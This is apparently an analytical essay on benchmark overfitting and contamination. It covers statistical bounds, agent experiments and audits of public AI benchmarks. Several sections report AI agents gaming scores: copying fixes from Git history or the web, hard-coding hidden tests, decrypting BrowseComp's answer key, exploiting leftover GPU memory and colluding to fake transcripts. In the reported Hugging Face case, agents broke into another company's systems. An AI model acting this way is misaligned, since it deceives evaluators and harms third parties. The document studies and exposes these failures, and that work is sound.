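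For ImageNet's 50,000 items and an allowed error of one point, the ordinary union bound covers 257,397 models fixed in advance. Taking similarity between models into account raises this number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that every item is either so easy that all models get it right or hard enough that their mistakes on it are independent. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* objects that this assumption is difficult to verify, and Mania and colleagues acknowledge that real ImageNet models do not satisfy it exactly.

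Even a bound that covers 100 million models is enough for only about 26 yes-or-no answers to an adaptive optimizer, because each answer can double the number of models the bound has to cover. Similarity between models probably helps explain why ordinary tuning is fairly harmless, but it does not explain how benchmarks stay reliable after giving out thousands of detailed scores.

The number of classes is another candidate, since more answer options slow down the best attacks. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* also shows that an attacker can get around this protection by using a good model to reduce a 1,000-class problem to nearly a two-class one. Its best attack on ImageNet used an ordinary model in three ways. Using the model's class probabilities as a prior gained only 0.42 points. Concentrating on the 10,000 images about which the model was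 least confident raised the gain to 1.44 points. Limiting each answer to the model's two most likely classes, which included the correct one for 85.3% of images, raised it to about 3 points.

*Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined how much overfitting is possible for any number of classes. This worst-case result does not explain why ordinary teams overfit so much less. A large number of classes can't explain the Kaggle results in general either. The meta-analysis included 40 contests scored by AUC, which normally involves only two classes, and most of those also showed little sign of overfitting.

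### The description-length bound

A better explanation counts the information in the final model instead of the information in all the scores that led to it. Suppose M is a finite set of descriptions, fixed before anyone draws the test items, and a fixed procedure turns each description into a model without using those items. Every such model is then independent of the test, so the error limit for submissions fixed in advance applies, with the number of descriptions |M| in place of k:

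ε = √( ln(2|M|/δ) / (2n) )

The bound covers all the descriptions at once, so the optimizer can look at any number of scores before picking one.

There are 2^b descriptions of exactly b bits. With n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, a 50-bit description limits the error to about 14 percentage points. A lookup table with one bit per label needs 1,000 bits, which raises the limit to 59 points. That limit guarantees nothing, because even a guesser's perfect score is only 50 points too high. With 50,000 test items, the limits for 50 and 1,000 bits fall to about 2 and 8 points.

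Modern networks have millions of parameters, so writing them all out would make the bound useless. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* instead measures the much shorter instructions that an imaginary expert would need to train an equally good model from scratch. The expert knows everything that was known when the test set was created and nothing discovered since. The test may have influenced later knowledge, so the expert can't use that knowledge to decode the instructions. For example, the instructions can include "train with momentum 0.9" without explaining momentum, which is an older technique, but they must explain batch normalization, which came later and might owe its popularity to good results on this very test.

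The paper gives such instructions for two well-known ImageNet models. Those for ResNet-152 are between 426 and 1,032 bits long, depending on how one counts the bits in English text and whether the expert already knows AlexNet, an influential earlier network. The model's measured error was 4.49%, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among its top five guesses. For these instruction lengths, a sharper version of the bound that takes advantage of the low error rate gives upper limits of 7.39% to 9.49% on the model's true error.

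So the test could overstate ResNet-152's performance by at most three to five points, however many models researchers had tried before it. This bound is useful but not very precise, and it depends on people judging what an expert with no knowledge of later work would understand. Researchers cannot forget years of benchmark results to check whether the instructions are sufficient.

### Bertran, Roth and Wu's experiments with agents

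A new run of an AI agent has no memory of earlier runs. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used this to test the description-length explanation directly. They gave an agent, the *explorer*, a training set and let it write code and train models. It chose each next step using scores from a separate validation set. The researchers also kept a holdout set that no agent saw. All the agents were instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

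The eight tasks were predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of sentences, classifying images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, and training a diffusion model for images, a language model, and a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. The validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 items, except for the language task, which had five million tokens (words or parts of words). The explorer's instructions were neutral: try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose among them.

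Each time the explorer achieved a new best score, another agent read the explorer's full record and wrote two summaries of the strategy, one of at most 64 tokens and one of at most 32. A fresh agent, the *reproducer*, received one summary and the training set. It had no access to the validation data, the validation scores or the explorer's code. If the reproducer's model scored about as well as the explorer's, everything useful the explorer had learned from validation scores must have fit in the summary.

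Reproducers came within 5% (relative) of the explorer's score at 38 of 41 checkpoints, with either summary length. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. The summary for one CIFAR-10 model listed only its layer sizes, dropout rate, learning rate and batch size. For one language model with about 30 non-standard settings, summaries could be cut to 16 tokens without hurting holdout performance, but performance fell sharply at 8 tokens.

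Bertran and colleagues tested whether the reproducers could have done this well from general knowledge alone by running them on six of the tasks with the summary left blank. The reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries added information beyond general knowledge. The explorer's validation and holdout results also stayed close together on all eight tasks, over as many as several hundred attempts.

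The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 32 tokens can carry more than 500 bits, and on 5,000 validation items the bound then allows an error of about 20 points. The bound is this loose because it treats every string of 32 tokens as equally likely, including nonsense. It also applies only to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

### One-bit feedback

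Bertran and colleagues also limited what the explorer could learn. For each model, it received only one bit, indicating whether the model had beaten the previous best. Blum and Hardt's original Ladder returns a rounded score instead. Bertran's team set a limit of 50 submissions and seven improvements in advance.

This allows a tighter count than one bit per answer. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier model to compare it with. The seventh improvement is therefore determined by where improvements two through seven fall among the remaining 49 submissions. There are about 14 million possibilities, or about 24 bits, compared with 49 bits for 49 unrestricted yes-or-no answers. With 5,000 validation items, the error limit is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh, and all seven limits hold together with 95% confidence.

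Explorers with one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat those with full scores on the holdouts of all eight tasks. On the five classification tasks, a sharper version of the bound limited the gap between validation and holdout scores to roughly 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gaps were 0.0 to 1.9 points. Unlike the reproduction test, this bound applies directly to the explorer's own models. The explorers apparently had little use for the exact scores because they were mostly choosing between methods that differed enough for a yes or no to be sufficient.

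### Explorers that could read the validation data

In another experiment, the explorer could open the validation set, including the labels, and load it in its own code. It was told to maximize validation performance at all costs and that earlier agents had achieved very strong results on the same task. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, again in relative terms. For example, a model with 88% accuracy on validation would exceed this threshold if its holdout accuracy were below 80%.

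On every task, the agents found the obvious method of training on the validation data. Some fine-tuned a finished model on it, some mixed it into the training set, and others switched to it entirely in a second phase of training.

A description counts as short only if someone without the test data can carry it out. "Train on the validation data" does not meet this condition, so it doesn't break the link between short descriptions and honest scores, even though it is only a few words long. The reproducer did not have the validation set and had instructions to ignore any part of the summary that referred to it. The summary could have passed on the advantage only by containing the data itself.

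Bertran and colleagues gave the reproducers summaries of up to 128 tokens and flagged a checkpoint whenever the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Validation more than 10% better than holdout | 38 | 0 |
| Smaller gap or none | 6 | 58 |

The test caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints (100% sensitivity) and cleared 58 of the other 64 (91% specificity), but the setting was favorable. With so few overfitted checkpoints, the true miss rate could still be about 8%, or higher if checkpoints from the same run tend to resemble each other. False alarms would also matter more where overfitting is rare. If 5% of results were overfitted, only about a third of the flagged ones would be real cases.

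The test is also fairly coarse. An explorer with 94% accuracy would pass even if its reproducer reached only 90%, so the test would miss the one-point effects seen on Kaggle. It would miss a model that had memorized the validation data before the experiment, because the reproducer would have memorized the same data.

### How much was due to access and how much to the prompt

Bertran and colleagues always changed the access and the prompt together, so their experiments leave two of the four combinations untested.

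| | Neutral prompt | "At all costs" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Validation and holdout stayed close on all eight tasks | Not tested |
| Readable validation data | Not tested | Gap above 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints |

On five of the eight tasks, the researchers also made overfitting easier in other ways. On CIFAR-10, for example, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and mislabeled 10% of the training and validation images. The diffusion, reward-model and language tasks kept their original data, and agents trained on the validation set there too. So the behavior doesn't require small or noisy validation sets, although they probably enlarged the gaps.

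The agents could not have trained on the validation data without being able to load it, and the paper states that every exploit depended on this access. How much the prompt contributed is unknown. An agent with a neutral prompt might have left the validation data alone, or used it as extra training data without seeing anything wrong with that. An agent with the aggressive prompt and access only to scores might have tried something like the majority-vote attack.

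*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that the choice of agent also matters. Two frontier coding agents ran unsupervised in the same loop, building and improving a program that processes transcripts of Quran recitation. One kept to general solutions even when this measurably lowered its score. The other pursued the score by any available means, including memorizing the rows it was scored on. Each behaved consistently across all its runs. An agent that can read the scoring data therefore won't necessarily game the score, but choosing between agents by score alone tends to favor the one more willing to do so.

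## Finding answers the optimizer can read during a run

Bertran and colleagues deliberately gave their agents the validation labels. Several builders of public benchmarks have unintentionally left the answers, or strong hints about them, where an agent can find them during a run.

The effect on the score depends on how often the agent copies what it finds and on what it could have done anyway. Let r be the share of all items that the agent passed by copying, and s the share of those items that it would have passed without the answer. Copying then raises the score by

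r × (1 − s)

An agent that copies half its answers gains 50 percentage points if it could have solved none of the copied items itself, but only 10 if it could have solved 80% of them. Reports of cheating usually give a figure close to r, the fraction of answers copied, which can be several times larger than the inflation of the score.

### Reference answers stored with the test

WebArena tests whether agents can carry out tasks on websites, such as finding a shop's best-selling product of 2022. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences*, an audit of 13 benchmarks, found the reference answers to all 812 WebArena tasks in plain text in one configuration file on the agent's filesystem. For many tasks, the evaluator compares the agent's answer with the stored string. The auditors wrote a short program that looks up the task number and returns that string. It got every string-matching task right without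 opening a web page.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied an automated auditing tool to ten benchmarks, including WebArena. Its WebArena exploit combined the exposed answers with weaknesses in the string matching and passed more than 90% of the tasks. Programs like these have no ability at the task, so s is zero and the whole score is inflation. Because they are auditors' demonstrations, they show how much reading could add on WebArena but don't measure how much any ranked model gained from it.

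Exposed answers were a major flaw in only two of the ten benchmarks, WebArena and MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. Most of the other exploits interfered with the evaluation or its output.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents complete tasks at a command line, the exposure was real. Teams submit their own agents to its leaderboard, and Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* names several that had the answers:

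- Pilot, from QuantFlow, copied each task's folder of tests into the agent's environment during setup. QuantFlow said this was an accident of how it had adapted its own testing code.
- ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing a file of notes for itself. In several cases it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the notes.
- OB-1, from OpenBlock, carried encrypted solutions inside the agent program.

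Terminal-Bench removed Pilot and OB-1 from the leaderboard and changed ForgeCode's affected trials to zero. Under its new policy, a model that exploits a loophole loses the points for that trial, while a submitter who supplies task-specific information loses the whole entry. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but an accidental upload inflates the score as much as a deliberate one.

Changing a trial's score to zero also assumes that s is zero, so the corrected score is probably somewhat lower than the one the agent would have earned honestly.

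### Fixes in repository history and on the web

SWE-bench is a family of coding benchmarks built from real bugs that developers have already fixed. For each task, the agent receives a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its repair. The code comes as a Git repository, which stores successive saved versions called *commits*. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that resetting a repository to an earlier commit only changes which version is current. The later commits stay in storage until a cleanup deletes them, and the default cleanup keeps recent ones. The fix was therefore often still in the agent's working folder, where the agent could read it with one or two commands. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) notes that this leak occurred first in SWE-bench and later in SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks.

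Reading the history isn't gaming in itself, since developers often consult old commits to learn why the code is the way it is. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding model, includes instructions for judging whether an agent cheated. The instructions count reading past commits as normal debugging and reading the future fix as a leak, with a warning that confusing the two is the most common source of false accusations. NIST draws the same line by asking what would be available in the realistic setting that the test imitates. A developer facing a new bug has the project's history but not the fix.

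The best-known case is IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a reported SWE-bench score of 81.4%. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences* reports that researchers found the model had copied the answer from the commit history in 24.4% of its runs, and that the corrected score was 76.2%. Wang and colleagues instead say it copied about a quarter of its correct answers, which would be 20% of all tasks. Under either description, counting every copied run as a failure would have lowered the score by about 20 points or more. The actual correction was 5.2 points, which implies that the model could solve roughly three-quarters of the copied tasks without the answer.

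A larger measurement comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an auditing agent examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort on SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix. Across all runs, it found the published fix on the public web in 57% and extracted it from the repository's history in 9%.

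Cursor then repeated the tests with the history removed and the network blocked, apart from software package downloads.

| Model | Benchmark | Standard score | Sealed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
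| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 passed about 55% of all tasks with a retrieved fix (63% of the 87.1% it passed), but sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14.1 points. It could apparently have solved about 74% of the tasks it passed with a retrieved fix by itself, which is almost exactly its overall success rate in the sealed environment. This suggests that the model looked up fixes routinely, not just when it was stuck.

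The inflation also distorts comparisons between models. On the multilingual benchmark, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points in the standard scores but by 6 in the sealed environment. Composer 2.5 beats Opus 4.6 by nearly 3 points in the standard scores but trails it by more than 4 in the sealed environment.

Some of these differences may come from something other than copying, because the sealed environment also removes older commits and online documentation that an honest agent might use. Jain adds that the gaps depend on the prompt, and that telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts. Cursor also has a commercial interest, since it prefers its own private benchmark to public ones. But its model had the largest gap in the study on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the result more believable.

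Some clues were indirect. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program, but the installed copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Another agent obtained the hidden test files and special-cased them by hard-coding the exact error message the tests required.

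SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed future commits from the official environments, but Cursor's stored copies dated from before the fix. Two scores on "SWE-bench" may therefore come from agents with very different access. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes one of the stricter versions, which deletes all history after the date of the bug report and blocks the network. Blocking only GitHub is less effective. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI lab Poolside reports that agents in its own tests searched for solutions elsewhere on the web when they could no longer reach GitHub.

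### Searching after the answers are gone

Gui tested whether agents would still look for a fix in an environment that no longer contained one. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, FFmpeg (video software) and LLVM (compiler software). The repositories had no future commits, the network was off, and the agents could only read and plan.

Nearly every model searched anyway. They looked first in later commits, then in Git's raw storage, and finally on the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the source code or the hidden tests. In one run, a DeepSeek model working on a Linux bug reasoned that the set-up looked like a benchmark, so the fix might still be in the repository. More models tended to search when the task was harder. The only two tasks on which no model searched were correcting a malformed email address and adding a file-type label.

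No search could raise a score here, because there was nothing to find. Gui's counts measure how inclined the models were to look. They are probably somewhat too high, because listing the system's installed libraries counts as the most serious kind of search, although programmers do this for ordinary reasons. Gui accepts that the reason was ordinary in one task, about a build failure, where even Opus 4.8 inspected the installed packages.

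Apart from that, Opus 4.8 made no attempts, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. This is hard to reconcile with Cursor's finding that the same model retrieved the fix in most of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro. The blocked network doesn't explain the difference, because Gui also counted failed attempts to get online. The two studies used different tasks, instructions and tools, any of which could have contributed to the difference. So a model's clean record in one environment is weak evidence about its behavior in another.

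Gui attributes the searching to training in environments that leaked answers. In reinforcement learning, a copied fix earns the same reward as an original one. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) offers some support. When its developers trained another model, Qwen3-32B, in SWE-bench environments that still contained the fixes, the model tended to look for future commits. However, they detected this by counting certain commands, and the example they give lists the whole history, which Gui classes as honest work.

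### Leftover copies in build folders and memory

A copy of the solution can remain elsewhere on the disk even when the repository is clean. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents across many kinds of task, describes a model that copied a missing function from a complete version left in a folder by an earlier build. Another model recovered its target code from a second source directory and then fixed the broken imports. These models could use ordinary file commands, without Git's history or the web.

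KernelBench asks a model to write *kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics processor, and scores them on correctness and speed. The evaluator runs a reference implementation and the submission, then compares their outputs. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that some submitted kernels computed nothing and still passed, because the evaluator read their output from the same region of memory as the reference result. A kernel could reserve memory for its answer, receive a block that still held the correct values left over from the reference run, and return it unchanged.

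This earned full marks for correctness and made the kernel look extremely fast, since doing nothing takes almost no time. The model never saw the values, unlike an agent that opens an answer file. Its submission picked them up during scoring, so hiding files from the model while it worked would not have helped.

Copied results can be implausibly fast, so the lab suggests comparing reported speeds with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 processor can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second at the relevant precision, so a kernel with a reported time below 0.138 milliseconds has not done the calculation.

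### A scenario name in CausalGame

An agent can also gain a lot from information that contains no answers. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can discover hidden causes by experiment. The agent designs a drone by dividing protection among seven components. It can test designs on 200 drones before submitting one final design, which the evaluator scores by the share of a 1,000-drone fleet that survives.

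Each of the 14 scenarios has a hidden mechanism that makes the obvious design a poor one. In one group of them, a working antenna makes a drone easier for the enemy to detect. The surviving drones therefore tend to have damaged antennas, which can lead agents to strengthen the antenna when they should leave it weak.

The simulator's interface returned the scenario's internal name along with the list of possible actions. One name included "trap" and "env_shift", from which an agent correctly inferred that conditions would change between the trials and the final test. Across 13 affected models, agents repeated the hidden name in their final reports in 20% to 62% of trials. Survival on those trials was 9 to 28 points higher than in a repaired version without the name, with an average gain of 18.5 points.

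A name that picks out one of 14 scenarios carries at most log₂ 14 bits, or about 3.8, which is less than an exact score on the 1,000-item test carries on average. The bounds on overfitting don't limit the name's value, because they limit how far a submission can fit the accidents of a particular sample. The scenario name describes the mechanism that affects every drone, including the 1,000 new ones in the final test. The agent's design really is better, and testing more drones from the same scenario would confirm it. But the higher survival rate is no longer evidence that the agent can work out a mechanism from experiments.

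The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. GLM-5.1, the model with the highest leak rate, rose from 66% to 94%, but Chen and colleagues calculate that the best possible designs achieve 78% to 85%. Knowing the scenario's name can't improve a design beyond the optimum, so it can't explain the whole increase. Chen and colleagues also identified the leaked trials from the agents' reports. Some agents may have used the name without mentioning it, and those that mentioned it may have differed in other ways.

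Looking for shortcuts sometimes lowered a model's score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro looked beyond the name and requested the simulator's full configuration through administrative functions. It often spent so many steps probing the interface that it never submitted a valid final design. Chen and colleagues excluded these failed runs from the survival averages.

### Decrypting the answers to BrowseComp

BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. Its published version is encrypted so that agents don't come across the answers while searching. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, from The Decoder, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 got around the encryption. The model came to suspect that its question belonged to a benchmark and worked through a list of known ones, ruling out one after checking 122 of its questions. Once it had identified BrowseComp, it found the encryption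 method and password in public source code. It then located a copy of the data that its tools could open and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

Encrypting answers with a public password prevents accidental exposure, such as an answer turning up in a search result, but an agent that recognizes the test and can write a short program can still decrypt them.

The effect on the score was tiny. In a corrected version of the model's system card, Anthropic reports that an improved check flagged 11 problems with unintended solutions in the multi-agent version of the test, a count that isn't limited to decryption. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, and 8 of the answers were still correct, which puts s at about 73%. The other 3, out of 1,266 problems, lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. The value of s is close to the figures for IQuest-Coder and Opus 4.8 on coding tasks, though 11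 cases are too few to read much into the match.

For the single-agent version, Anthropic flagged 3 more solutions and simply marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. If the model would also have solved about three-quarters of those problems in a second run, the flagged solutions had inflated the score by less than 0.1 points.

An agent with all 1,266 answers could in principle have scored perfectly. The damage stayed small at least partly because a benchmark normally runs each question separately, so an answer key that one agent has decrypted doesn't help the others unless they can communicate.

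### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during an evaluation meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

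The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and submit a *flag*, a secret string that serves as proof of success. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours of contacting one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any of their tasks.

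The agents did not think the key was enough, because they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also examine their transcripts to confirm that they had obtained the flag through the intended weakness. The scorer made no such check. Agents that had already seen a generated flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. The agents put much of their joint effort into making the record look legitimate, and they looked for ways to alter the tested programs, the transcripts and the grading.

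The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents were looking there for records of other ExploitGym runs that would help them understand the scorer. Wijk and colleagues judged that this was a stronger motive than finding answers, since the agents could already produce the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Activity fell after a few days, partly because many runs had ended and partly because the agents had found little that helped them trick the scorer.

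The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to read records, which would have left the ExploitGym scorer unchanged, but they had to break into another company's systems to do it. An agent that opens an answer file in its own workspace makes a score misleading, and the benchmark's builder can fix the problem by moving the file. Once an agent gets past access controls to reach information, it harms the people whose systems it entered, whether or not the score changes.

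The agents made this worse by mistakenly believing that the scorer checked their transcripts. If they had known that nothing did, they could apparently have submitted the generated flags and stopped. That would have corrupted the benchmark scores, but it would have given them much less reason to attack anyone. This doesn't mean builders should publish every detail of their scorers, since accurate knowledge would have made the fake results easier to submit. The belief in a transcript check discouraged the obvious form of cheating, but the agents tried to defeat the supposed check instead of giving up on impossible tasks.

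The conclusions about motive are based largely on the agents' written reasoning and messages, which may be incomplete. OpenAI supplied the data, more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and could redact non-public information from the published account. The investigators took no payment and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

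## Finding test material and grader preferences learned in training

A sealed environment can stop an agent from looking up answers during a run, but it cannot remove what the model learned in training. Developers train language models on text from across the web, which includes many public benchmarks and their answers. They then train the models further on tasks that often resemble benchmark tasks, and reward outputs that score well.

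This training can affect a later score in three ways. The model may have memorized the answers to particular test items. It may be familiar with the type of question because it practised on thousands of similar ones. Or it may have learned what its *grader*, the person or program that scores its outputs, tends to reward.

Memorized answers don't help on new items of the same type, so testing with new items exposes them. Familiarity still helps on new items, so it counts as true performance in the sense used here. It misleads only people who read the score as a measure of something broader. Knowledge of the grader also helps on new items, as long as the same kind of grader scores them.

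### Writing new questions to match old ones

The most direct check for memorized answers is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones and compare a model's scores on the two sets, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a set of math word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Human annotators wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models.

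Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets by the number of steps in the solution and the size of the answer, then tested the match. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Other annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models too old to have seen GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

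The most overfitted models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models scored lower, while the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's test items tended to have larger drops (a rank correlation of 0.6), which suggests partial memorization. But even Phi-2, which dropped 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

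A model with no gap may still have memorized the test. Memorization raises a score by r × (1 − s), the same formula as for copied answers, so a model that has memorized every answer but could solve 97% of the problems anyway gains only 3 points. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation for the leading models. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have kept test data out of only its largest model. Chance can also hide a small gap. With about 1,200 problems in each set and accuracy near 80%, a difference of up to 3 points could be sampling error.

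Grade-school math is now too easy to separate the best models, so recent checks use harder tasks. MaxxBench makes small changes to 89 DeepSWE programming tasks, such as requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the tests to match. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

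These drops are larger than any on GSM1k but harder to interpret. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never contributed to the public projects, which limits contamination. The models may have trained on similar tasks without seeing these, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls *benchmaxxing*. The changes may also have made the tasks harder, and the comparison includes no older model to rule this out.

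Another approach is to use questions that people wrote after the model's training data ends. This works only if the later questions don't repeat earlier ones, and they often do. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type prompts and vote on the answers. It found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% including close variants. Later questions may also differ in difficulty, and developers often continue training a model on newer data after its main training ends.

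*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares benchmarks to look for scores that became inflated after a benchmark's release. This method requires no new questions, but an unusual rise in scores could also come from legitimate work on the skill being tested.

### Getting a model to reproduce the test

Researchers can also look for memorized items by checking whether a model can produce parts of a test that it couldn't work out. One method hides an answer option and asks the model to guess it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three models guessed correctly much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new options, probably because the options followed a pattern, so a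 correct guess doesn't prove that the model has seen the item.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used a stricter method on four *base models*, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote the next questions in the test set, in order and with the correct answers. An item counted as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched, apart from capitalization and spacing.

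Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a misspelling of "example" in one of them. MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1% and Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%. The method produced some false matches. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model given one sentence can often write the other.

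The paper then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last. Hy3's fell only from 79.9% to 78.6%. But this correction assumes that a model could not have solved any of the items it had memorized. The published figures also allow a comparison of ERNIE's accuracy on the items it reproduced and on the rest:

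| Benchmark | Share reproduced | Accuracy on those items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 85.4% | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 92.4% | 86.5% |

On GSM8K, the correction lowers ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. If ERNIE could solve the problems it reproduced as well as it solved the others, memorization added less than 5 points, not 74. Memorization could have added more, because ERNIE may have memorized some of the other problems too imperfectly to reproduce them exactly. Only testing on new problems could settle this. The corrected scores are lower limits, so they don't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

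Exact matching also misses indirect exposure. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that removing the original questions from training data can leave paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data based on the test. A model trained on these could know an answer without being able to recite the question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* therefore warns that a result of zero does not prove that the training data was clean.

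Assistants and agents can show more specific signs of exposure to test material. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a harmonization in the style of Bach but does not specify how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. It mentioned hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks while working normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When asked to list its instructions, it mentioned hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for Kimi K3.

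Some of these rules could be good guesses, since choirs have conventional vocal ranges. Also, an automated judge did the counting. The best evidence against guessing comes from an earlier report by Schaeffer and Räuker. When they edited task files to contradict hidden rules the model had stated, it kept following the old rules.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that it had selected in 2024 with the help of software engineers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the tests were faulty and that models had been trained on some of the solutions. Tests that reject correct work make scores too low, while training on the solutions makes them too high.

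To check the tests, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (27.6%), all of which its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that were difficult for a strong model. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500.

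In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination by having GPT-5 question them about every task. GPT-5 had the task's description, tests and reference solution, and 15 turns to draw out details the other model should not have had. A separate judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed those details itself. In some cases, each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced the new code and the line numbers where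 it belonged.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One had a faulty test that required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't explicitly request. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the Django web framework had added this parameter around version 4.1. An honest programmer without that knowledge would probably have failed, so the test favored a model that had read about the fix.

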